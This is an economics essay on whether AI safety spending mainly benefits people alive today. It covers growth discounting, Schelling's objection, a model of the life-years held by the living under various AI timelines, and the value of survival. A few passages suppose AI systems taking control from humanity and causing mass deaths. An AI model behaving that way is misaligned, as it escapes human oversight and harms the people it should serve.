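# What AI safety spending is worth to people alive today: near-term catastrophe risk and the objection from richer descendants

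## The objection from richer descendants and the reply from near-term risk

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems doing what people intend and to prevent them from causing large-scale harm. Governments, companies and charities fund it with money they could spend on other things. Supporters often justify the spending by the danger of a global catastrophe, an event that kills most people alive, and some also count the loss of all the generations who would then never live. Economists' standard objection to appeals on behalf of later generations is that those generations will probably be much richer than the present one, so a sacrifice made now for their sake transfers wealth from poorer people to richer ones.

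The reply is that an AI catastrophe could come within a decade or two. In that case, safety spending would mostly protect people who are already alive, including those who pay for it.

### How growth lowers the weight of later benefits

Economists compare benefits at different dates with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year it lies in the future. Small rates have large effects over long periods. *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Climate Change to Our Children*, by Dietz, Groom and Pizer, describes a common formula that gives a rate of about 3% a year, at which a dollar of benefit in 100 years is worth giving up only 5 cents today. The formula assumes that our descendants will be far better off than we are.

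The usual way to get from that assumption to a number is the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928. Start with a society that consumes an amount c per person. One more unit of consumption adds less to the well-being of a rich person than of a poor one, and economists commonly write its value, the marginal utility, as c^(−η). The number η (eta) sets how fast the value falls. With η = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich; with η = 2, a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, an extra unit in t years is worth (1+g)^(−ηt) of what it is worth now. Pure time preference, δ (delta), takes off a further percentage each year only because the benefit comes later. Together they give the weight of a later benefit:

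weight = (1+δ)^(−t) × (1+g)^(−ηt)

A single annual rate r produces the same weight if 1+r = (1+δ)(1+g)^η. For small rates this comes very close to a simple sum, which is the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is the sum of pure time preference and ηg, where g is the growth rate. The ηg term, called growth discounting, reduces the weight given to a benefit because its recipients will be richer.

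If δ = 1%, η = 2, and consumption grows by 2% a year, people in 50 years will consume 2.7 times as much as people do today. That growth alone cuts the value of an extra unit of consumption to about 14% of its value today, and pure time preference over the same period lowers it to about 8%. A society that followed the rule would therefore pay at most 8 cents now for a dollar of consumption in 50 years.

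Now let consumption grow by 20% a year for only 10 years. People end up 6.2 times as rich, and the weight falls to about 2.4%. Ten years of such growth discount a benefit as heavily as some 76 years of growth at 2%. (At this speed the simple sum, 41% a year, is a poor approximation, and only the full formula gives the right weight.)

Both results depend heavily on the parameters. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses a pure time preference (δ) of 0.41% and an η of 1.02, which would leave the benefit with about 30% of its weight in the slow case and 15% in the fast one. Economists can measure some of what goes into choosing a discount rate, but *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues that the choice also involves taking a stand on how income should be spread across generations. Philosophers have mostly argued about δ. Ramsey called pure time preference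 "ethically indefensible", as Beard and Kaczmarek recall in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. But δ hardly matters when growth is fast, because nearly all the discounting comes from the growth term. Setting δ to zero raises the weight after ten years of 20% growth only from 2.4% to 2.6%.

### Schelling on who pays and who gains

The economist Thomas Schelling made the question of richer descendants central to his writing on climate policy. He argued in *Intergenerational Discounting* (1995) that cutting emissions is unlike saving for one's own old age, because the people who give up consumption are not the people who later enjoy it. The policy therefore redistributes income, he wrote, and "we rarely deliberately transfer consumption from the less to the more well-to-do."

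Schelling also thought that growth would dwarf the damage, at least in rich countries. He wrote in *Greenhouse Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, that if warming cut agricultural productivity by a third over half a century, Americans would still reach in 2051 the income per head they might have reached in 2050. If growth is that strong, worrying about the victims of climate change can look like asking Mexico to send resources to a drought-stricken California. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues use this comparison to convey the sceptics' view in *The Comparative Importance for Optimal Climate Policy of Discounting, Inequalities, and Catastrophes*.

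Schelling expected Western Europe, North America and Japan to pay for climate policy for decades, and he expected most of the benefit to go to the descendants of people in poor countries. Those descendants would be much richer than their grandparents but probably still poorer than the people who had paid. In *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000) he therefore described the spending as a kind of foreign aid, with consumption moving from richer to poorer. Summaries are wrong if they suggest he thought climate policy simply takes from the poor and gives to the rich.

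Schelling objected that this aid passes over the people who need it most. He wrote that it would be strange to give up one or two per cent of national income for fifty years for Indians and Chinese not yet born, but less than a tenth as much for those alive now (reprinted in Tol, 2026, *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate change*). If rich countries offered $200 billion a year to protect poor countries' climate in fifty years' time, he expected the poor countries to ask for the money right away.

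There are two objections here. The first treats the world as a single average consumer who grows richer, and it follows directly from the Ramsey rule. The second is that the living poor have a stronger claim on the money than anyone later. The two can lead to different conclusions. Budolfson and colleagues built a climate model with five income groups in each region and varied who suffers the damage. When damage fell in proportion to income, a higher η lowered the optimal carbon tax, as the Ramsey rule suggests. When damage fell more heavily on the future poor, a higher η could raise the tax, though not at a pure time preference of zero. Average growth alone therefore can't show whether the people who benefit from a sacrifice are better off than those who make it.

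The average-consumer objection is stronger when applied to AI, because many of the people who expect dangerous AI soon also expect that the same technology, if it goes well, will speed up growth enormously. In the fast case above, an extra dollar for people ten years from now counts for less than an extra dollar for people fifty years from now under ordinary growth. *Costs and Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Reduction* (Schelling 1998) argues that future generations could bear the cost of cutting emissions more easily than the present one, and a critic can add that richer people should likewise pay for their own protection from AI. That reasoning suits a slow problem, but protection against a sudden catastrophe has to be paid for before it happens.

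### The reply from near-term risk

The reply accepts that later people may be richer. What it disputes is that they are the main beneficiaries. It runs:

1. AI may cause a global catastrophe within a decade or two.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill most people now alive.
3. People now alive pay for the spending that would make it less likely.
4. So much of the benefit goes to the people who pay and to their contemporaries, and the spending is not mainly a transfer to richer others.

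The argument also assumes that spending lowers the risk, which its defenders have to show separately. Its first premise rests on forecasts, and the conclusion is weaker the later the catastrophe is expected, because more of the people paying today will have died of other causes by then.

The overlap between generations came up earlier in the climate debate. The Crooked Timber post *"Future Generations" Are Already Here* (2012) pointed out that many children alive today will still be alive in 2100, so there is no clean line between present and future people. The people alive today who will see the end of the century are now children, but a catastrophe ten years away would also kill their parents and most of their grandparents.

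The third premise holds only loosely, because taxpayers and donors in a few rich countries would supply most of the money, while the protection would cover some eight billion people. Most of those people are still strangers to an American taxpayer, and most are poorer. The spending is therefore still partly a transfer, but it goes from richer to poorer people alive at the same time, which is the opposite of what the objection alleges.

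Pure time preference, the δ in the Ramsey rule, becomes relevant again when the person who pays is also the person who benefits. Schelling thought it irrelevant to redistribution because it concerns postponing one's own consumption, and paying now to be safe in ten years is much closer to that. At δ = 1%, a benefit ten years away loses only about a tenth of its weight. The growth term could reduce the weight far more, because a payer who survives into a boom will also be richer, but whether that makes her survival worth less is a separate dispute.

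### From a better pitch to a claim about value

The argument that reducing AI risk is worthwhile even without special concern for distant generations developed in 2022 within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members had come to see AI safety as part of longtermism. William MacAskill, the philosopher most closely associated with the term, defines longtermism as the view that we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. *Strong* longtermism is the view that this is the key moral priority of our time.

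In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, objected to the "long-termism" label. He cited a forecast that put a 10% chance on transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and he told readers under about fifty that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". People can care about that risk without a theory about people in the year 30,000. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued the same year for a similar change in how the case is presented.

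The journalist Matthew Yglesias made the point for general readers in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, written after he read MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He imagined a charity worker who, while checking a bed-net programme, finds a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. She would have to convince others that the parasite exists, but the general outlook on charity that led her to find it would be irrelevant. Yglesias thinks the dispute over AI is likewise a factual one about whether the danger is real, since hardly anyone doubts that averting a real danger would be worthwhile.

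Two years later, *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (Herd, 2024) began by observing that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away. In Herd's experience, people who first said that advanced AI would not kill anyone often turned out to believe that it would not arrive in their lifetimes. When a commenter pointed to Alexander's post, Herd agreed that the argument was the same and thought it had become more urgent, because many forecasts had shortened since.

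These are mostly claims about persuasion. Alexander wrote that philosophers who are longtermists should say so, and limited his advice to conversations with everyone else. One reading, in the longtermism newsletter Future Matters, was that he thought the word "longtermism" may be worse for branding, but not that the philosophy was worse. MacAskill questioned even the advice on persuasion, replying under Alexander's post that messages about longtermism and about existential risk had done about equally well in tests with the educated public. When respondents in the same research rated how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last, though MacAskill did not make much of that result. He also worried that the new pitch might lead some people to want AI sooner, because those who care mainly about the present generation may decide that the risk is small and the possible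 benefits to themselves are vast.

The claim that safety spending is worth its cost to living people is harder to establish. A stronger version is that it does them more good than other uses of the money. Alexander came near the stronger version when he wrote that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely disagree in practice, but his own example shows how they could. Suppose that one can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills ten billion, and that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. The two options do equal good for the living, each equivalent to averting 100 million deaths, but preventing the war is far better if one also counts the generations who would never be born. Alexander doubted that such choices come up often.

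Eli Lifland examined such arguments in 2022 and concluded that putting existential risk first does require counting future people. Yglesias answered that talk of priorities is "a little bit fake", because one person's efforts on AI soon run into diminishing returns. He argued that a columnist who repeats the warning every week only becomes tedious, and can still give a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health. That may well be true of a columnist, but it is less convincing for a government or a large foundation, where money spent on one cause is unavailable for others.

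Philosophers disagree about how much the unborn count. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) bases its argument for reducing existential risk on the vast number of beings who can be expected to live in the far future. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Someone who holds this view still regards the deaths of eight billion living people as an immense loss, and the reply from near-term risk depends only on that loss.

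To compare the loss with a budget, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $500 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $5 million. The VSL measures how people trade money against their own safety, not the price of any named person's life, so it suits an argument in which the people paying are also the ones at risk.

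## Working out how much of the benefit goes to people alive today

The later the catastrophe is expected, the smaller the share of the benefit of safety spending that goes to people alive today, and the weaker the reply from near-term risk. By then, some of these people will have died of other causes, and the rest will be older, with fewer years left to lose. The population at risk will also include people born in the meantime.

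### From a date to a share

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that if a global catastrophe in 2035 were prevented, about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. Thornley calculated this by combining a projection of the US population by age with life-expectancy statistics.

A simple model shows why the share is so high at ten years and how quickly it falls afterwards. It is a rough calculation with no published source, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

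Imagine a population in which everyone lives exactly L years and b people are born every year. There are then b people at each age, and on average they have half a lifetime left. A catastrophe that killed all of them would destroy b × L²/2 life-years. Now put the catastrophe T years in the future. Everyone alive today will be at least T years old by then, so b × (L − T) of them remain, with (L − T)/2 years left on average. Together they lose b × (L − T)²/2 life-years. Dividing the second total by the first gives

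share of life-years = (1 − T/L)²

The share of victims is larger, at 1 − T/L. The life-years figure has a square because people alive today make up a smaller part of the population as time passes and each of them also has less life left. With L = 80 the results are:

| Years until the catastrophe | Share of victims alive today | Share of life-years, people alive today | Share of life-years, people now 18 or over |
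|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 77% | 42% |
| 20 | 75% | 56% | 28% |
| 35 | 56% | 32% | 11% |
| 50 | 38% | 14% | 2% |

These shares hold even if some people survive, as long as the catastrophe kills the same fraction of every age group, and they rise if it mostly spares young children. The share of victims is the right column if all deaths count equally, as they do when everybody is assigned the same value of a statistical life. The life-years column is better for anyone who thinks a death at 20 is a greater loss than a death at 75.

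At ten years the model's 77% is close to Thornley's 80%. Part of the gap probably comes from the low American birth rate, which leaves fewer young children in 2035 than the model assumes. If births fall by 0.5% a year, the model gives 79%. If they rise by 1% a year, slightly faster than the world's population is growing now, it gives 71% at ten years and 49% at twenty. Shortening L to 73, roughly the current life expectancy worldwide, lowers the ten-year figure to 74%. The share for the whole world is therefore probably a few points below the American one.

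Shulman and Thornley also estimate that 14.6 billion American life-years would be at stake in a catastrophe in 2033. That is about 44 years for each of the 330 million Americans in their calculations, close to the model's 40. The match is worse for deaths from other causes. In the model, 12.5% of people die within ten years, about twice the 6.45% that they give for Americans. They compared the population in 2025 with the projected number of people aged ten or over in 2035, so immigration in between may make their figure too low. The difference matters little here, since most people who die in the next ten years are old and have few years left to lose.

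The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the reply from near-term risk. According to that reply, safety spending mostly protects the people who pay for it, but children don't pay. If the catastrophe came in ten years, today's adults would account for 42% of the life-years lost and today's children for 34%. Adults would still be 65% of the victims, but they would account for most of the lost life-years only if the catastrophe came within about five years. A safer claim is that the spending protects the people who pay and their children. This still answers the objection about remote and richer descendants, since few parents think of a child's survival as a transfer to a stranger.

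### What the forecasts imply

The recent forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

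Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't fully check this estimate because some of the findings behind it are redacted.

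Forecasts like these change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had already moved his median date for AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Three months later, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also moved his expected date for fully self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027.

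These revisions hardly change the share of the benefit that goes to people alive today. Counting from 2026, they would get 90% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2030, and 98% for one in 2027. The slower forecasts change the share much more.

In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey published by Portfolio, notes that the estimate was 2061 in 2016 and 2047 in 2023. When asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the respondents answered 2098. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap between the two answers is so wide. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

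The slowest of the main forecasts comes from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

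If the catastrophe came in the same year as the AI, the formula would give:

| Milestone | Date | Years from 2026 | Share of life-years, people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 1 | 98% |
| AGI, experts' 25% date | 2039 | 13 | 70% |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 | 64% |
| AGI, superforecasters' median | 2047 | 21 | 54% |
| AGI, experts' median | 2050 | 24 | 49% |
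| AGI, experts' 75% date | 2065 | 39 | 26% |
| All occupations automatable | 2098 | 72 | 1% |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI could do AI research better than people without being good at law or accounting. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Someone could therefore expect AI to surpass people at AI research in 2027 but expect the panel's AGI much later.

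The evidence is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both findings could be correct.

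Todd (2026), however, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. This is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, though 18 months of progress is a weak test of a forecast about 2050.

### The arrival of AI is not the date of the catastrophe

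All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and none gives the year in which people would die. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi separates several dates that people tend to confuse, including when a capable system is developed, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AI visibly takes over, and when everyone dies.

Some people now expect the early steps very soon. Lifland wrote that he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But losing control isn't the same as dying, and Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction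 and others a gradual loss of influence.

The money has to be spent before the point of no return, but the date of the deaths determines who the victims are. Suppose AI systems took control in 2028 and their rule led to mass deaths in 2045. Safety spending would be urgent today, yet people now alive would account for only 58% of the life-years lost. If the deaths came ten years after the milestone, that share would drop from 98% to 74% for the AI Futures Project's date of 2027, and from 49% to 33% for the panel's date of 2050.

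A catastrophe could also come before the panel's dates, because an AI system might help someone cause one long before it could do the work of a good accountant. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of the gap, so the shares in the table above are a starting point. They would be lower if the catastrophe came long after those dates.

### Averaging over the possible dates

A median doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, so the share should be calculated for each possible date and then averaged, with each date weighted by its probability. In the simple model, the total number of life-years at stake is the same at every date, so the average needs no further adjustment.

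The panel's forecast gives a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. This example leaves that chance out because it makes the whole benefit smaller but doesn't change who receives it. The remaining probability splits equally among four periods, with boundaries at 2039, 2050 and 2065. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year within a period and the catastrophe happens when it arrives, people alive today hold on average 85% of the life-years in the first period, 59% in the second, 37% in the third and 10% in the last. The overall average is 48%.

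That is almost the same as the 49% for the median year, but only because two errors cancel. The long tail of late dates lowers the average, and the formula's curve, which is steep at first and flatter later, raises it.

When opinion splits into two camps, using the median date can badly misstate the share of life-years held by people alive today. Suppose a catastrophe, if it comes at all, has a 40% chance of coming in 5 years and a 60% chance of coming in 60. The median is 60 years, when people alive today hold 6% of the life-years, but the correct average across both dates is 39%. Forecasters are now split in roughly this way. Someone who gave equal weight to a catastrophe in 2027 and to the panel's whole range of dates would put the share at about 73%.

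Averaging also shows that the early part of the panel's forecast matters most to living people. The panel puts half of the probability before 2050, and that half accounts for three quarters of what living people stand to lose. Someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away can therefore still find that most of the benefit to the living depends on the chance that it comes early.

Strictly, each date should be weighted by the chance of a catastrophe then, not the chance that AI arrives then. The two sets of weights differ if early arrival is more dangerous, for instance because it leaves less time to prepare. If arrival before 2050 were twice as dangerous as later arrival, the panel's average would rise from 48% to 56%.

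### Which people count

The calculation so far includes only people alive when the money is spent. Philosophers call this version of the person-affecting view presentism. Another version, necessitarianism, includes everyone who will exist whatever we choose. If a girl born in 2031 dies in a catastrophe in 2036, a presentist in 2026 would leave her out, but a necessitarian would include her if she would have been born with or without the safety spending. Neither would include the children who would have been born after 2036 if the catastrophe hadn't happened.

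If everyone alive on the day of the catastrophe counts, the whole loss counts. If the catastrophe is ten years away, this makes the benefit 1.3 times as large as on the presentist view, which counts only people alive today. That difference hardly affects a decision that rests on guesses about the risk. The benefit is 1.8 times as large at twenty years and about 7 times as large at fifty.

Necessitarianism faces the non-identity problem, which grows with time. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive, and any large policy changes when people meet, move house or go to bed. Within a few decades, most of those born under one policy would be different people from those born under another. Suppose that without safety spending, a girl named Ana is born in 2060 and dies in a catastrophe in 2076, and that with the spending, another girl, Beth, is born instead. The failure to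 spend isn't worse for Ana, because she would not otherwise have existed.

Read strictly, necessitarianism counts few of the people born long after a major decision, so at fifty years it is close to presentism. It includes nearly everyone only if we count how many people will exist in either case and ignore whether they are the same individuals. Many people will find that sensible, since it seems absurd that Ana's death should matter less because of an accident of timing. But it gives up some of the original idea that an outcome must be worse *for someone*.

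Presentism is also awkward because the group it counts keeps changing. For a catastrophe in 2076, a presentist today counts 14% of the life-years, while a presentist in 2066 would count 77%. A government that reasoned like this would tend to put off protection against distant dangers, and its successors could wish it had started earlier. There is much less room for such regret when the catastrophe is ten years away.

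### When the objection regains force

The objection from richer descendants holds only if most of the benefit goes to people who aren't yet alive. In the model, that happens when (1 − T/80)² falls below one half, which is about 23 years after 2026. That puts it around 2050, almost exactly the expert panel's median date for AGI, or a few years sooner if births grow by 1% a year. By headcount, people alive today remain the majority of victims until 2066.

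The share of life-years belonging to people alive today falls by about two percentage points for each year later the catastrophe happens, with no sudden drop in 2050. A reader who expects a catastrophe within fifteen years can treat the objection from richer descendants as minor, because at least two thirds of the life-years belong to people already alive. If the catastrophe happens in 35 years, two thirds belong to people not yet born, who would also be about twice as rich as people today if consumption grew by 2% a year.

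The objection also depends on the beneficiaries being much richer, which is hard to combine with their mostly being people not yet born. If AI soon makes the world enormously rich, most of those who enjoy the wealth will be people alive now. If AI comes late and growth stays ordinary until then, the beneficiaries will mostly be new people, but their gain in wealth will be far smaller. The objection is strongest against a catastrophe that comes late and after a long boom, for example if AI transforms the economy in the 2030s but becomes dangerous only in the 2070s.

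Climate policy is a clearer case of benefits going to people not yet born. In the model, today's children who are still alive in 2100 would account for less than 1% of the life-years at stake in that year.

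## Deciding whether growth should discount the benefit

Growth may be a reason to discount the benefit of safety spending even if, as the reply from near-term risk assumes, most of that benefit goes to the people who pay and their children. Those people may be several times richer in ten years, and the growth term in the Ramsey rule gives an extra dollar less weight when it goes to a richer person, whether or not that person paid for the spending.

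The conclusion is still mostly right, but the better reason for it is that safety spending mainly buys survival rather than extra consumption.

### Who benefits and what they receive

The reply runs two questions together. One is who benefits, the people who pay or people who live later. The other is what they receive, more consumption or a better chance of staying alive. Either answer to the first can go with either answer to the second:

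| | Extra consumption | A better chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| The people who pay | A pension. Growth discounting applies, because a richer pensioner gains less from each dollar. | A seat belt, or AI safety spending against a catastrophe in ten years. Growth discounting does not apply. |
| People who live later | A dam that raises harvests in 2100. Growth discounting applies, and the payers get nothing back. | AI safety spending against a catastrophe in 2100. Growth discounting does not apply, but the payers get nothing back. |

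The objection from richer descendants is that the people who pay get nothing back and the people who benefit hardly need the money. Short timelines address only the first complaint. If AI safety spending produced extra consumption for people alive today, growth discounting would still apply in full, as it does to a pension.

The objection that richer descendants will need the money less fails no matter when a catastrophe would happen, because safety spending buys them a lower risk of death. People in 2100 may be so rich that another dollar means little to them, but they would lose at least as much by dying as anyone does now. A late catastrophe still weakens the reply from near-term risk, but not because of growth.

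Many safety programmes would do both kinds of good. Work that stops an AI-assisted attack on the banking system protects consumption, and growth discounting applies to that part of the benefit. Growth discounting can also work in reverse, because a catastrophe would probably leave its survivors poorer. Beard and Kaczmarek note that expecting a catastrophe gives egalitarians a reason to care more about later people. At η = 2, a dollar that reaches someone with half of today's consumption counts four times as much as a dollar today.

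### A two-period model

A model with only two periods, now and later, shows where the growth term comes from. A person consumes c₀ now and c₁ = (1+g)c₀ later, so g here is growth over the whole period. Her well-being from consuming c is u(c), and she multiplies later well-being by β, a number slightly below 1 that stands for pure time preference. Her total is

u(c₀) + βu(c₁)

Suppose a project costs her one dollar now and pays R dollars later. The dollar costs her u′(c₀), her marginal utility today, and the payment brings her R × βu′(c₁). Because marginal utility is c^(−η), the ratio of u′(c₁) to u′(c₀) is (1+g)^(−η). The project is worthwhile if

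R × β(1+g)^(−η) > 1

That is growth discounting, and the person it applies to is helping nobody but herself.

Now suppose she buys safety instead. She has an income of y and spends x of it, which leaves c₀ = y − x. Her risk of dying before the second period is p(x), and it falls as she spends more. If she dies, her later well-being is zero. If she lives, it is V₁, the value of the rest of her life. She chooses x to make

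u(y − x) + (1 − p(x))βV₁

as large as possible. Unless it is best to spend nothing, her best choice satisfies

u′(c₀) = −p′(x)βV₁

The Stanford economist Charles Jones derives this condition in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) for a society that faces a one-off risk of extinction from AI. The left side is the well-being a person loses by spending one more dollar. On the right, −p′(x) is how much that dollar reduces her risk, with a minus sign because p falls as x rises. If βV₁ is worth $10 million to her in today's money, she should keep spending as long as each extra dollar cuts her risk by at least 1 in 10 million.

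The factor (1+g)^(−η) does not appear in the calculation for safety spending. It applied to the first project because that project added a little consumption to a life that would go on anyway, and extra consumption is worth less to a richer person. Safety spending affects whether a person has a later life at all, so everything she would enjoy in that life counts, not just a little extra consumption.

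Growth affects this condition only through V₁. A richer life is normally a better one, so the prospect of a boom gives her more to lose and strengthens the case for safety.

### How much growth adds to the value of survival

It adds less than one might expect. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a common formula for well-being in one year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η)

The constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets it by assuming that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person there consumes in a year. If we set American consumption today at 1 and η at 2, then ū is 7 and the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

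A year of life today is therefore worth 6 units of well-being. Doubling consumption once raises that to 6.5, twice to 6.75, and three times to 6.875. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the value of a year never exceeds 7. There is a limit like this whenever η is above 1, because marginal utility then falls so fast that even endless growth adds only a finite amount. V₁ is then limited too, provided that life is finite or that distant years count for less and less.

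At η = 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year by a sixth, and at η = 3 by only a twelfth. At η = 1 there is no ceiling, but a 6.2-fold rise in consumption (ten years of 20% growth) still adds only 30%. A high η makes the objection from richer descendants severe for consumption, but it leaves the value of survival almost unchanged. AI could raise V₁ much more by lengthening life than by making people richer, because the ceiling does not apply to extra years.

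The formula is a poor guide at low incomes. With η = 2, it assigns zero value to a year of life for someone who consumes a little under $6,000 a year, a seventh of the American average. That would make such a life no better than death, and many people live on less. The formula may describe what happens when well-off people become richer, but it is unsuitable for comparing their lives with those of the poor.

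Fairness might give another reason to discount survival. Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and this applies to years of life as well as to dollars. But the ceiling limits the effect, because a 6.2-fold rise in consumption raises the well-being in a year of life only from 6 units to 6.84. A prioritarian who weighted each unit in inverse proportion to the person's well-being would discount the benefit by about 12%, just enough to cancel what growth added.

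### A benefit of $1.27 trillion in ten years

Analysts can reintroduce growth discounting without noticing when they express survival in dollars. Suppose a benefit of $1.27 trillion, a figure from a government cost-benefit test for living citizens, represents lives saved in ten years. Suppose also that consumption grows by 20% a year until then, δ is 1% and η is 2. The calculation that follows has no published source, but it needs only the formula for the weight of a later benefit.

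The answer depends on what happens to the value of a statistical life (VSL) as people become 6.2 times as rich:

| Change in the VSL over the ten years | Benefit in today's terms |
|---|---|
| None | about $30 billion |
| Rises in proportion to income | about $186 billion |
| Rises with income to the power η | about $1.15 trillion |

The $30 billion figure comes from treating the benefit as a cash payment to people who will be much richer, which reduces it to 2.4% of its value. But the $1.27 trillion measures what people would pay for their own safety, and richer people can pay more. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, each life is worth 6.2 times as many dollars in ten years. If it rises with the square of income, each life is worth 38 times as many, which exactly cancels the growth term and leaves only pure time preference.

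The two-period model supports the last row, or a figure slightly above it. A VSL converts the well-being in a person's remaining life into money by dividing it by the marginal utility of a dollar. When growth cuts the value of an extra dollar to 1/38 of what it was, the same well-being is worth 38 times as many dollars. Discounting those dollars for growth then cancels the increase. Jones's formula also counts the higher quality of a richer life, and with η = 2 it gives $1.31 trillion.

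If the VSL rises only about in proportion to income in practice, that would be evidence for a lower η. With η = 5/6, Jones's formula always values a year of life at six times annual consumption, so the VSL rises exactly in proportion to income, and the benefit comes to $1.56 trillion. The $186 billion figure requires using one value of η for dollars and another for lives.

Doing that may be defensible because economists use η for three things that could have different values: how much people dislike risk, how willing they are to shift consumption from one year to another, and how much a society should care about inequality. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner acknowledge that their model cannot separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing.

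But anyone who mixes the values has to accept that, with $186 billion, saving a life in ten years does only 16% as much good as saving one now, even without any pure time preference, because the person will be richer. With $30 billion, saving one person today outweighs saving 38 people in ten years, which is hard to justify.

To guard against this mistake, *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies* (Claxton, Asaria and colleagues, 2019) recommends converting a policy's different effects into equivalent amounts of health, health-care cost or consumption before discounting them. Analysts then count the rise in the VSL as part of the value of the lives saved, and the discount rate does not have to reflect several considerations at once.

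Pure time preference is still a reason to discount the benefit, and it could matter more than growth. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and were less patient about health than about money. At that rate, the $1.27 trillion would shrink to about $73 billion even without growth. At the rates of about 5% that economists use in models of the whole economy, it would shrink to $780 billion.

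The experimental figure is very uncertain, and applying it over ten years probably exaggerates people's impatience, because they tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Even so, a calculation meant to follow people's own preferences cannot simply set δ at 1%.

### Spending now and saving less

Critics are right that growth matters within a single life. If a woman consumes $50,000 a year and expects to consume $310,000 a year in ten years, then with δ = 1% and η = 2 she should save a dollar until then only if it will return at least $42. She would do better to stop paying into her pension and to borrow, if a bank will lend to her, but her expected growth in consumption gives her no such reason to stop wearing a seat belt.

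If everyone expects to be rich, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using this effect to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. With δ = 1% and η = 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 2% when consumption grows by 1% a year and 31% when it grows by 30%. Fear of extinction would also raise the rate, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save.

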